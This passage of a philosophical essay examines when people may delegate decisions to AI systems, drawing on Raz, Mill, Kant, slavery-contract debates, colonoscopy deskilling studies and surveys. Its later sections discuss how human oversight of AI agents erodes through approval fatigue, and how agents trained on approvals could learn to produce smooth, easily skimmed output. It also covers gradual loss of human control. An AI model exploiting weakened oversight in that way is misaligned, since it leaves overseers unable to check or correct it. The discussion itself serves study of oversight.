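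As Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, Raz thought that a legitimate command gives people both a reason to act and a reason to set aside the considerations against it, so the skier should not weigh the closure against the fresh snow. In this respect, obeying an authority is more like delegating a decision than taking advice.

Software rarely commands anyone, so it has authority only by analogy, but Raz drew the analogy himself. In a passage that Kirby quotes, he compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device, because in each case a person uses her own judgment to decide to rely on it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, discusses Raz's theory alongside AI in government, and *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) uses it to discuss generative AI in law-making. The latter paper stresses that authority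 is always limited to particular people and a particular scope. A tax program may therefore have authority for a nurse with two jobs but not for the accountant who tests it, and its authority for the nurse covers her tax return but not her savings.

According to Kirby, Raz thought consent could make an authority legitimate only in marginal cases, where the authority almost qualified without it. Someone who freely decides to invest by horoscope may keep her autonomy by Prunkl's standard, but the horoscope has no authority over her, because she would do better by thinking. Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. A tax program can meet this requirement because an accountant can check its results. A program that picks husbands is much harder to check, because nobody can compare a marriage with the ones that did not happen.

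The philosopher Travis Quigley objects that Raz's reasoning does not support setting one's own judgment aside completely. He argues that a person is likely to get better results by obeying the state out of automatic habit but breaking that habit when something looks wrong. His objection concerns the law, but it applies at least as well to software. A nurse who earned €38,000 ought to notice a mistake if the program reports that she owes €61,000 in tax.

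### Taxes, treatments, partners and votes

Raz added an independence condition, which exempts matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. According to Kirby, the main reason for the condition is that autonomous people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. The condition can give someone a reason to decide for herself even when she would do better, by every other measure, to follow somebody else.

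Calculating tax is an easy case because it has a correct answer, and hardly anyone's life is more her own for having worked it out without help. A retired bookkeeper who enjoys the puzzle has a reason to do her own return that most people lack.

Choosing a treatment involves deciding what will work and what matters to the patient. If a patient has pneumonia, she wants the antibiotic that will cure it, and there is good reason to follow a system that picks the right one more often than her doctor does. Suppose instead that a drug would probably give her another year of life but make her hands too numb to play the piano. A system can forecast both effects, but it is partly up to her to decide how much playing the piano matters. The Vatican's rule against ever delegating treatment decisions to AI covers both cases, but the independence condition supports it only in the second.

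The choice of a partner is the clearest example of a decision to keep for oneself. Even if a program could predict which of two men a woman would be happier with in ten years, choosing one of them herself is part of what commits her to him. He would have reason to be hurt if he learned that she had simply accepted the program's prediction. She can still let the program introduce them, because an introduction leaves the choice to her.

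Voting is harder to classify. A program with information about a citizen's interests and every party's manifesto might well pick the party that served her best. But a single vote almost never changes the result, so she would gain very little from casting it more wisely. This suggests that much of a vote's value lies in taking part. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that the right people must exercise power, and that they must do so properly and for good purposes. A vote is a small share of power, and on this view it matters that the citizen herself uses it. Still, plenty of voters follow their party's recommendation in a referendum on drainage, and it is difficult to see what they lose. Deciding for oneself seems to matter more for some questions on a ballot than for others.

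The stakes don't seem to explain these differences, since people already let AI systems trade shares and drive cars, as Kozlovski (2023) points out in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. Suppose somebody must choose between working as a musician, which offers artistic pleasure, and working as an accountant, which offers financial security, and he cannot say that either is better. If the jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the choice. It usually doesn't, so they cannot be equal.

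In such a case there is no right answer for a machine to find. Kozlovski argues that the person has to commit himself to one kind of life, and that doing so creates a reason that did not exist before. If he delegates the choice, he gives up this power. This explains well why the normal justification thesis does not apply to some decisions, since nobody can be more accurate than he is about a question without an answer. But the argument goes too far if it means that every hard choice must stay with people. A week by the sea and a week in the mountains may also be good in ways that cannot be compared, and a family can let an app choose between them without giving up much. The argument therefore applies only to hard choices that also shape the person's life.

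### Decisions that people owe to each other

The independence condition is about who should decide a person's own affairs. It does not help a defendant being sentenced, because he was never going to choose the sentence himself. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that he still loses something if an AI system chooses it, even if experts agree that the sentence is correct. He is entitled to recognition respect, the respect due to every person as a moral agent. To show it, somebody has to understand what the sentence will do to this particular man's life and take responsibility for imposing it. She makes the same argument about doctors and their patients.

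She thinks the judge loses something too. A judge who has to apply a law to the people in front of her keeps asking whether it is a good law, and she may stop asking if she only reads out results. Citizens who leave public decisions to AI could similarly lose the sense that they are responsible for their society.

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, also thinks that the debate about replacing judges has focused too much on whether decisions conform to the law, and too little on whether anyone explains them and answers for them. But he does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge, and this caution seems right. Susienka proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. People can often waive a right, and a defendant who trusts a program more than a tired magistrate might want to waive this one. That would resolve the complaint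 made on his behalf, but not the worry about what judges and citizens lose, because he cannot consent for them.

### Judgment that grows through use

John Stuart Mill gave another reason to decide for oneself in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise their perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only through use. Mill accepted that someone who never used them might still end up on a good path. He imagined machines in human form that built houses and tried court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with them.

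Better machines therefore do not refute Mill. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* uses his argument against a recent proposal by Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Second-Order Decisions*. Sunstein favours "Choice Engines", AI systems that steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, while leaving every option open. Cosmos Institute replies that a woman who accepts the engine's choice of car may get a better car, but she has not practised weighing price against safety or working out what she cares about. After ten years of making every important choice this way, she can still reject a recommendation, but she may no longer be a good judge of when to do so. As her judgment worsens, it becomes more sensible for her to defer to the engine.

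Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine treats the woman's liking for an impractical sports car as a lapse, it will count talking her out of the car as a success. This is also a problem for Raz's thesis, which depends on being able to tell whether a person follows her own reasons better. The tax office provides an independent standard for judging a tax program, but there is no such standard for a taste in cars, or at least none that the engine could not influence over the years.

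The evidence for Mill's claim about practice is stronger for particular skills than for judgment in general. Cosmos Institute cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Those students were still learning the subject. An adult who stops choosing her own insurance will probably get worse at choosing insurance, but not necessarily at choosing a career. Mill's comparison with muscles can even count against him here, since people who stop exercising one muscle can keep their strength in the others.

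### Results without achievement

Danaher's remark that the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner cannot take credit for the clean floor is part of a larger worry, which he sets out in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). He distinguishes moral agents, who can act responsibly, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm. People are normally both, but Danaher fears that as machines do more for them, they will become less able and less willing to act, and will mostly receive what the machines provide. If a village that has always organised its own flood watch hands the task to an AI system, it may be better protected, but the villagers will no longer be protecting each other.

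Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm later developed the point about credit in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). A good result is a person's achievement only if they contributed enough to it, for instance through effort or skill. A tourist who takes a helicopter to a summit enjoys the same view as a climber but has not climbed the mountain. The loss of achievement does not depend on how well the machine works. It matters only where achievement was part of what the person wanted, which is rarely the case for tasks like sorting an inbox.

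Defenders of delegation can reply that attention is limited, so handing over small decisions leaves more for large ones. A mother who no longer spends Sunday evening on bills can use the time to talk to her son about whether he should leave school. Mill could accept this, because his contempt was for people who let the world choose their plan of life, and a person makes only a limited number of choices of that kind.

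The reply is convincing if the freed attention goes to larger matters. Cowan's history of household appliances shows that other demands can quickly fill the time a machine saves. It also matters whether the person has already learned to decide. Children learn to handle money with sums they can afford to lose, so small decisions are partly practice for large ones. A 14-year-old whose assistant has always spent his pocket money has not had that practice, unlike a 40-year-old who delegates her shopping.

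### What people pay to keep control

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to decide for themselves. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately asked participants how likely they and their partner were to be right, so that overconfidence would not be mistaken for a wish for control. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

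Suppose the prize is €20, and a participant gives herself a 60% chance of being right and her partner 66%. A bet on herself is worth €12 on average and a bet on her partner €13.20. If she bets on herself, she gives up €1.20 on average, or about 9%, to keep control. At the average premium, she would switch to her partner only once his chance of being right reached between 65% and 71%.

A person may also want to keep a decision because she expects the other party to make it badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed an experiment to exclude this motive in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). One participant could keep the right to choose a project or give it to another participant whose interests differed. Whoever held the right also chose how much costly effort to make, which determined the project's chance of success. The first participant stated the minimum effort the other would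 have to make for her to hand over the right. At that level of effort, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

The researchers then turned the two arrangements into ordinary lotteries with the same odds and payments but no decision to make, and asked participants how much each lottery was worth to them. If people had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two equally. On average, they valued the lottery that matched giving up the right 16.7% more than the one that matched keeping it. For example, if the lottery that matched keeping control was worth €12 to people, they had required one worth about €14 to give control up.

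Both experiments used people as delegates, so some of the premium may reflect a dislike of depending on another person, which a machine might not provoke. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. This suggests that people want some control over machines too, but can be satisfied with a little. But Shaw and Nave's participants usually adopted a chatbot's wrong answers although they were free to work out their own. People may value control when an experimenter asks them to give it up, but forget about it when a chatbot gives them a fluent answer. Running the quiz bet with an AI system as the partner would measure how much people would pay to keep control rather than delegate to a machine.

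### Which tasks people would hand to an AI agent

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where people want to keep control. It reports a survey of 289 US adults, conducted between April and July 2026, about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. For one randomly chosen use in each area, each person said how much of the task an AI system should do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

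| Area | One of the five uses | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
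| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

Even for travel, the average is between "a moderate amount" and "a lot". People wanted the AI system to do everything in 15% of all answers and nothing in 16%. About 25% wanted to hand over the whole task for communication, the highest share for any area, while nearly 32% wanted no automation at all for mental health.

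Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how much they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. After adjusting for trust, expected savings and other factors, people wanted 0.077 points less automation for each additional point of worry on a five-point scale. Someone who was extremely worried would want about 0.3 points less automation than someone who was not worried at all. The same difference in trust was associated with a change of about 1.9 points. Worry about losing fulfilment is therefore related to what people want to delegate, but much more weakly than trust is, and a survey cannot show that either causes the preference.

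After accounting for the other factors, people did not want noticeably less automation for tasks whose results affected their long-term well-being or identity. This counts slightly against the idea that ordinary preferences follow Raz's independence condition, but the question was about the results of a task, not the value of deciding it oneself.

Many participants said in their own words that they wanted an agent to do most of a task and then ask for approval, for instance before confirming an appointment. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and regard it as a common preference. Participants asked for help or collaboration in about two-thirds of the usable answers, but explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in fewer than 9%. They were also judging imaginary agents, and about 62% had a positive view of AI, so a broader group using real agents might want a different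 amount of control.

### Wanting control and having reason to keep it

None of this shows that control is valuable. Kirby explains that, for Raz, whether someone has a reason to act generally does not depend on what she believes. A patient may have good reason to choose her own treatment even if she would rather not, and a driver who insists on choosing his own route may have no good reason to do so. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who argues similarly about driverless cars that a preference about whom to kill does not become moral just because millions of people share it.

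The experiments also found a wish for control that Raz's argument does not explain. People paid for the chance to bet on a quiz question themselves, although doing so does not make anyone the author of her life. Their wish must therefore have some other source, such as habit or the pleasure of winning by their own efforts, and the same source may account for part of their wish to control more important things.

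If a participant enjoys betting on herself, she still has some reason to do it. The enjoyment may be worth €1.20 to her, and in Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's formula it would lower her cost of deciding. But she has this reason only as long as she enjoys it. Mill's reason for exercising one's judgment, and Raz's for making some choices oneself, would apply equally to a woman who found deciding tedious and was delighted to let a machine do it.

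## Whether people may choose to stop choosing

A woman who is happy to let a machine make one decision might want it to make all of them, permanently. If she may delegate her taxes because the choice is hers, the same reason might also permit her to delegate all her other decisions. Philosophers have long argued about an extreme case, in which a person freely agrees to become a slave.

### Selling oneself into slavery

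Mill believed that society should let adults run their own lives as long as they do not harm others, but he would not let them sell themselves into slavery. He argued in *On Liberty* that freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free". His reason was that we respect a man's voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

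This cannot be the whole explanation, because other choices can end a person's liberty too. Mill would warn a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge but not stop him, although a fall could end all his later choices. Mill gave a better explanation in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People are usually the best judges of their own interests because they know their own situation, but nobody has this knowledge about the distant future. A man of 25 who decides irrevocably how he will live at 60 cannot know what his situation will be by then. Mill therefore doubted that any commitment, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from.

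Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a person who gives up his freedom gives up being human, because someone without a will of his own cannot act morally or have duties. He also thought that a person who sold himself into slavery could gain nothing from the contract, since the master would own whatever he paid the slave.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took the opposite view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He compared a person's authority over her own life with a state's authority over its territory. She may use it unwisely or even give it up, so a fully voluntary choice of slavery should in principle stand. But he accepted that courts could refuse to enforce such contracts, because hardly anyone would sign one with a clear mind and a court could not reliably recognise the exception. He also held that the more irrevocable a harm is, the more certain we should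 be that the person chose it voluntarily.

Mill and Feinberg would therefore reach the same verdict on nearly every real slavery contract. They would disagree more often about AI, because handing one's decisions to a helpful assistant is much less obviously mad than becoming a slave, and a clear-headed person might well want to do it permanently. Mill would still object to the permanence, but Feinberg would have to let her do it if there were strong evidence that she understood what she was doing.

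### Kant on immaturity

In his essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant worried that laziness leads people to let others think for them. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and he blamed people for it when they lacked courage rather than intelligence. He wrote that it is comfortable to have a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who chooses my diet, because I need not think if I can pay. A subscription to an AI assistant would be a similar example.

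People can become immature in Kant's sense without signing a contract. They grow fond of the condition and eventually become unable to think for themselves because they have never tried. This resembles what might happen with AI more closely than slavery does, since few people will decide on a particular day to stop making decisions.

Taken strictly, Kant's complaint would condemn anyone who lets a doctor plan their diet, which is hard to accept now that doctors know so much more than their patients. But Kant also held that a person may postpone enlightenment about what he ought to know, for himself and for a limited time, though renouncing it altogether would violate the rights of humanity. By this standard, someone could leave her investments to a program during a demanding year at work, but she could not resolve never to think about money again.

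### Where the analogy with slavery fits

The ethicist Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, applies the argument about slavery to AI. He imagines a world in which people still have wishes but can fulfil none of them without AI, and he thinks this would be inexcusable even if people chose it voluntarily. If we see people selling themselves into slavery, perhaps without realising it, he says we owe it to them to stop them. Like Kant, he compares such people to children, with AI as the parent who does all the grown-up work.

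Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, considers a harder case, in which the AI system is far more capable than people and sincerely acts in their interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot. People could keep making their own decisions and do worse, or they could submit to the system's decisions.

Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy. Krook thinks that anyone who would trade autonomy for comfort is making a similar argument, and he answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a strong reply to the slaveholders because the slaves were miserable, but it gives no reason to think that a person who contentedly lets a program plan her life is miserable too. Krook also assumes from the start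 that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, which is the point Feinberg would dispute.

The analogy with selling oneself into slavery fits best when delegation is both permanent and very broad. A person who irrevocably gave an AI system authority over her money, work, home and friendships would be doing what Mill objected to, even if every decision turned out well. His argument rests on the loss of all later choices, not on cruel treatment.

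The comparison with slavery fits less well in other respects. A slave has a master, who has interests and can punish, humiliate or sell him. An AI system need not have any interests, and much of what makes slavery terrible disappears without a master. However, a company that controls the system can still exploit its customers' dependence, for instance by raising the price. Most delegation is also partial and easy to end. Mill remarked that life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, which is different from giving it up. Letting a program order the groceries is a small limit of this kind.

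The remaining argument suggests that delegating a decision is acceptable only while the person who delegated it can take it back. Feinberg might object that this test is too strict, because adults often make irrevocable choices, such as selling a family house or being sterilised. But these choices fix an outcome without giving anyone else the power to decide. A woman who sells her house cannot get it back, but she still decides where to live next. The test applies only to transfers of that power, so it protects what Floridi and colleagues call meta-autonomy.

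Some people have good reason to make a delegation hard to end. A gambler who expects to beg for money may ask a program to control his bank account for six months and ignore his pleas. This seems acceptable because the arrangement is narrow and has a date on which he can reconsider. The test should therefore allow a delay before someone can end a delegation, but not an arrangement that never comes up for renewal.

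### The right to take a decision back and the means to do it

A contract can guarantee the right to end a delegation, but people also need the skill, staff, information and power to make the decision themselves again. The thirty households who let an AI system approve their small repairs can cancel at the end of any month. Suppose they want to do so after eight years. They still have the right, but they are much less able to use it because the retired bookkeeper has died, nobody remembers which roofer was reliable, only the system can read the records, and the insurer now gives a discount for automated approval.

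*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, which act fast, in unfamiliar situations and sometimes irreversibly. Switching off an agent does not recover money it has already sent. The analysis also points out that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works unattended. The households would have had to pay somebody to stay in practice at a job they had delegated to avoid doing it, and people who delegate to save time and money will be tempted to cut that expense too.

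### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

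Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study of 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients' examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

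The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou's main concern is that the patients may have differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, but this probably does not explain the fall, because doctors find more adenomas in men and the change should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could have a large effect, and Zhou could not tell whether all the later patients had been assigned to an unassisted examination at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way and found only this study.

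A Norwegian trial has since tested whether such a loss lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

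| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seem to have kept part of the gain after the AI was removed, but their patients were older by then, and this remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences. Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

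Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit that disappears when doctors stop using AI. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when software marks it, and a habit of this kind could well fade within weeks.

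The Norwegian result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that delegation is reversible in practice. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. For the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish team's estimated 31% fall in odds therefore looks unlikely, although the two teams counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

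AI can even help people acquire a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies on their own. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a tool that points things out to people can also teach them.

All these doctors took advice from the software but still held the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove, so they kept practising most of the skill. If a machine did the whole examination, they would practise none of it, and nobody has yet measured how quickly a doctor would regain the skill after several years without practice. Whether losing it would matter depends on the clinic's alternatives. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations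 with AI and 36.7% without. A clinic whose software never failed might accept some loss of unassisted skill in exchange for finding more adenomas, but the loss would matter if the clinic later wanted to cancel the contract.

### How overseeing an agent wears down the overseer

People who delegate to an AI agent often plan to supervise it and step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising itself makes people worse at stepping in. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency in which the system fails.

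An AI agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps prompting users for approval. After enough harmless requests, users stop reading and click "yes", which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. They also become less familiar with their own code, so they take longer to find even simple faults. Beginners may never learn enough to supervise an agent.

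Mitchell and colleagues add that bad supervision could make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later systems on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, later systems will learn to produce smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and users will check even less.

Critics may reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. Their first answer is convincing, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker, since much of it comes from users' own reports and studies of other tools. The Norwegian doctors also give the critics some support, although, unlike someone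 who only approves an agent's work, they examined patients themselves throughout.

The proposed remedies would make a delegation easier to take back. One is regular practice without AI, which Buijsman and colleagues also recommend. An organisation can also rotate its staff between assisted and unassisted work, ask them to write down their own view before they see the agent's output, and plant known errors in that output. If a supervisor catches only two of ten planted errors, she probably misses most of the real ones too, and her employer learns this before it has to rely on her. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may prefer systems that let them rely too much. A person who delegates at home would have to impose these measures on herself.

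### Small handovers that add up

Delegations that are easy to reverse one at a time may be very hard to reverse together. Suppose ten haulage firms each employ five dispatchers to assign loads to lorries. One firm gives the job to an AI system and cuts its prices by 4%, and within a year the other nine have followed. Each firm chose this voluntarily and can cancel at a month's notice, but if it hired its dispatchers back it would have to charge more than its rivals, and none of the firms can afford to do that. After a few years the local college closes its course for dispatchers, because nobody wants to train for a job that is disappearing.

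*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to nearly everything people do. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose to those that do not. People would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment", and this would make the machines more necessary. The process can continue without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone.

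Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned about what happens to society's large institutions. People influence these deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so businesses have to attract workers and please customers. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work, these reasons would weaken, and people could fall into the trap that Brynjolfsson described. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might at first grow richer while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even basic necessities, and the loss would be permanent.

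People's wishes might also change along the way. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system which faithfully does what people intend can still reduce their power to shape their future, because it also influences what they intend. In the paper's simulations, truthful, non-coercive AI advisers drastically changed simulated people's goals, even when the advisers' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The models were very simple, and real people have friends and habits that pull them back. Still, the result suggests that asking people whether they want a decision back may not reveal what they have lost. Mitelut and colleagues want designers to protect people's long-term agency as a separate goal.

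One good objection to the theory of gradual disempowerment is that competition need not favour firms that give up control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Errors may well deter firms while agents are unreliable, but less so as agents improve. Another good objection is that people could notice the trend and agree to stop it. European law limits how long lorry drivers may work, and because the limit binds all haulage firms, none loses business by obeying it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth against such rules. They might succeed, but companies have often failed to stop rules they opposed. A third is that people can own shares in machines, and vote, without being needed for work.

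These objections give reason to doubt that the process would end in catastrophe, but much less reason to think that delegations stay reversible when competitors all make them. The haulage firms are stuck even if everyone remains prosperous, and no single firm can get out by taking more care over its own contract.

### How seriously experts take the loss of agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", whose definition includes delegating key decisions to AI systems.

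This risk was not among the five that experts judged most severe or the five they most often named as a top concern. Both lists included weapons and cyberattacks. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths or comparable harm to rights or democracy.

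The ranking is a weak guide to how much a loss of agency would matter. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit attacks better than slow social change. A count of casualties also leaves out people who lose the ability to decide. The absolute figures, by contrast, could be too high, because experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them.

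The experts' written comments are more informative about reversibility. One feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that people could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong, and thought it might be possible to prevent this only in the next five years. Another put the main responsibility on users and said they need to think more critically when they delegate. More critical thinking would help the individual user, but it would not have helped the haulage firms, which all thought critically and reached the same conclusion.

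### Stars, sums and judgment

People have given up many skills without regret. Ships' officers once found their position with a sextant and tables, and clerks added long columns of figures in their heads. Satellite navigation and calculators now do both jobs better, and hardly anyone feels less free as a result. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat a lost skill as disempowering in itself. A ban on every delegation that people might find hard to reverse would have covered the calculator.

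The US Navy dropped training in navigation by the stars and brought it back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals. The Navy could restore the training because the tables still existed and some people still knew how to use them. A society does not need every member to keep a skill, as long as enough people keep it to teach the others. A whole profession can therefore meet the test more easily than one person living alone with her assistant.

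General assistants can take over more than these older tools. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves people to understand when arithmetic is useful and what the answer means. An AI system can increasingly handle that understanding too. Previous machines moved people on to more complex tasks, and it is not clear what people would move on to if a machine also handled those. Green similarly accepts depending on technology such as electricity, but distinguishes this from depending on something else for intelligence.

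The distinction is right, but it applies more to how people use an assistant than to the assistant itself. Someone who has a capable system sort her receipts and book her trains uses it much like a calculator. She knows what she wants and can check that it booked the right train. Her use is different when she also asks it which job to take, whether a friend has treated her badly, and whether she relies on it too much.

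A navigator who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still tell that his equipment is faulty when he reaches the wrong coast. Someone who has lost the habit of judging jobs and friends has no such sign that an assistant's advice is bad, because she would need that same judgment to recognize it. She can ask people who know her and compare the advice with decisions she makes alone, but these checks work only if she has kept up her friendships and kept making some of those decisions herself.

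## Whether a society can make this choice for its members

All thirty households who let an AI system approve their small repairs voted for it. A town almost never gets unanimous agreement, but it still has to decide many things for everyone. Suppose a town has too few nursery places, so council officers rank the 200 families who apply each year. In a referendum on letting an AI system rank them instead, 5,000 residents vote for it and 3,000 against. Prunkl's argument that people keep their autonomy when they delegate freely applies to at most the 5,000 who voted for the system.

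### Objectors, outsiders and later generations

Democracies often overrule minorities. The 3,000 who voted no have reason to accept the result, because they had an equal vote and may win the next one. But having a reason to accept a result is different from consenting to it. If the system ranks a mother from this group 140th, the council cannot answer her complaint by saying that she chose to let a machine decide, and has to justify the system to her in some other way.

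Other families had no vote, because they moved to the town afterwards or are foreign nationals. Most of the people who did vote have no small children and will never deal with the system. Like the bank that hands its lending decisions to a machine, they made a choice that mainly affects other people.

In fifteen years, many applicants will be people who were still at school when the town voted. John Locke thought that anyone who lives under a government tacitly consents to obey it. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume was surely right that staying is weak evidence of consent when leaving is so hard, and few parents would move house over a nursery ranking.

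Thomas Jefferson suggested a remedy in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every law should expire after 19 years so that each generation could decide for itself. Madison answered that this would make everything that depends on the law uncertain. That is a serious objection to an expiring constitution, but a much weaker one to an expiry date for a nursery system, provided that someone at the council still knows how to rank the families.

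Collective consent is a decision by a body with the authority to bind people who disagree, so it differs from many individuals each giving their own consent. It needs protections that individual consent does not, such as a hearing for the people affected and a real chance to reverse the decision later.

### Deciding and drifting

A society can also end up with machines making its decisions without ever choosing to. The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway because travellers preferred to drive or fly in good weather. Each chose freely, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the one reliable way out of town in a snowstorm, and some might have paid to keep it.

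Something similar could happen if the nursery officers bought a program that only suggested a ranking and they gradually stopped correcting it. The town would then have delegated the decision without a vote. German law tries to prevent this by allowing full automation only where a legal provision permits it.

Votes alone do not prevent drift, however. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how legislatures pleased with an AI system's work in one area could hand it a second and then a third. A majority would approve each step, but no majority would have voted for the final arrangement. This is a public form of gradual disempowerment, and a parliament can guard against it as Sarah could at home, by periodically reviewing all its delegations together.

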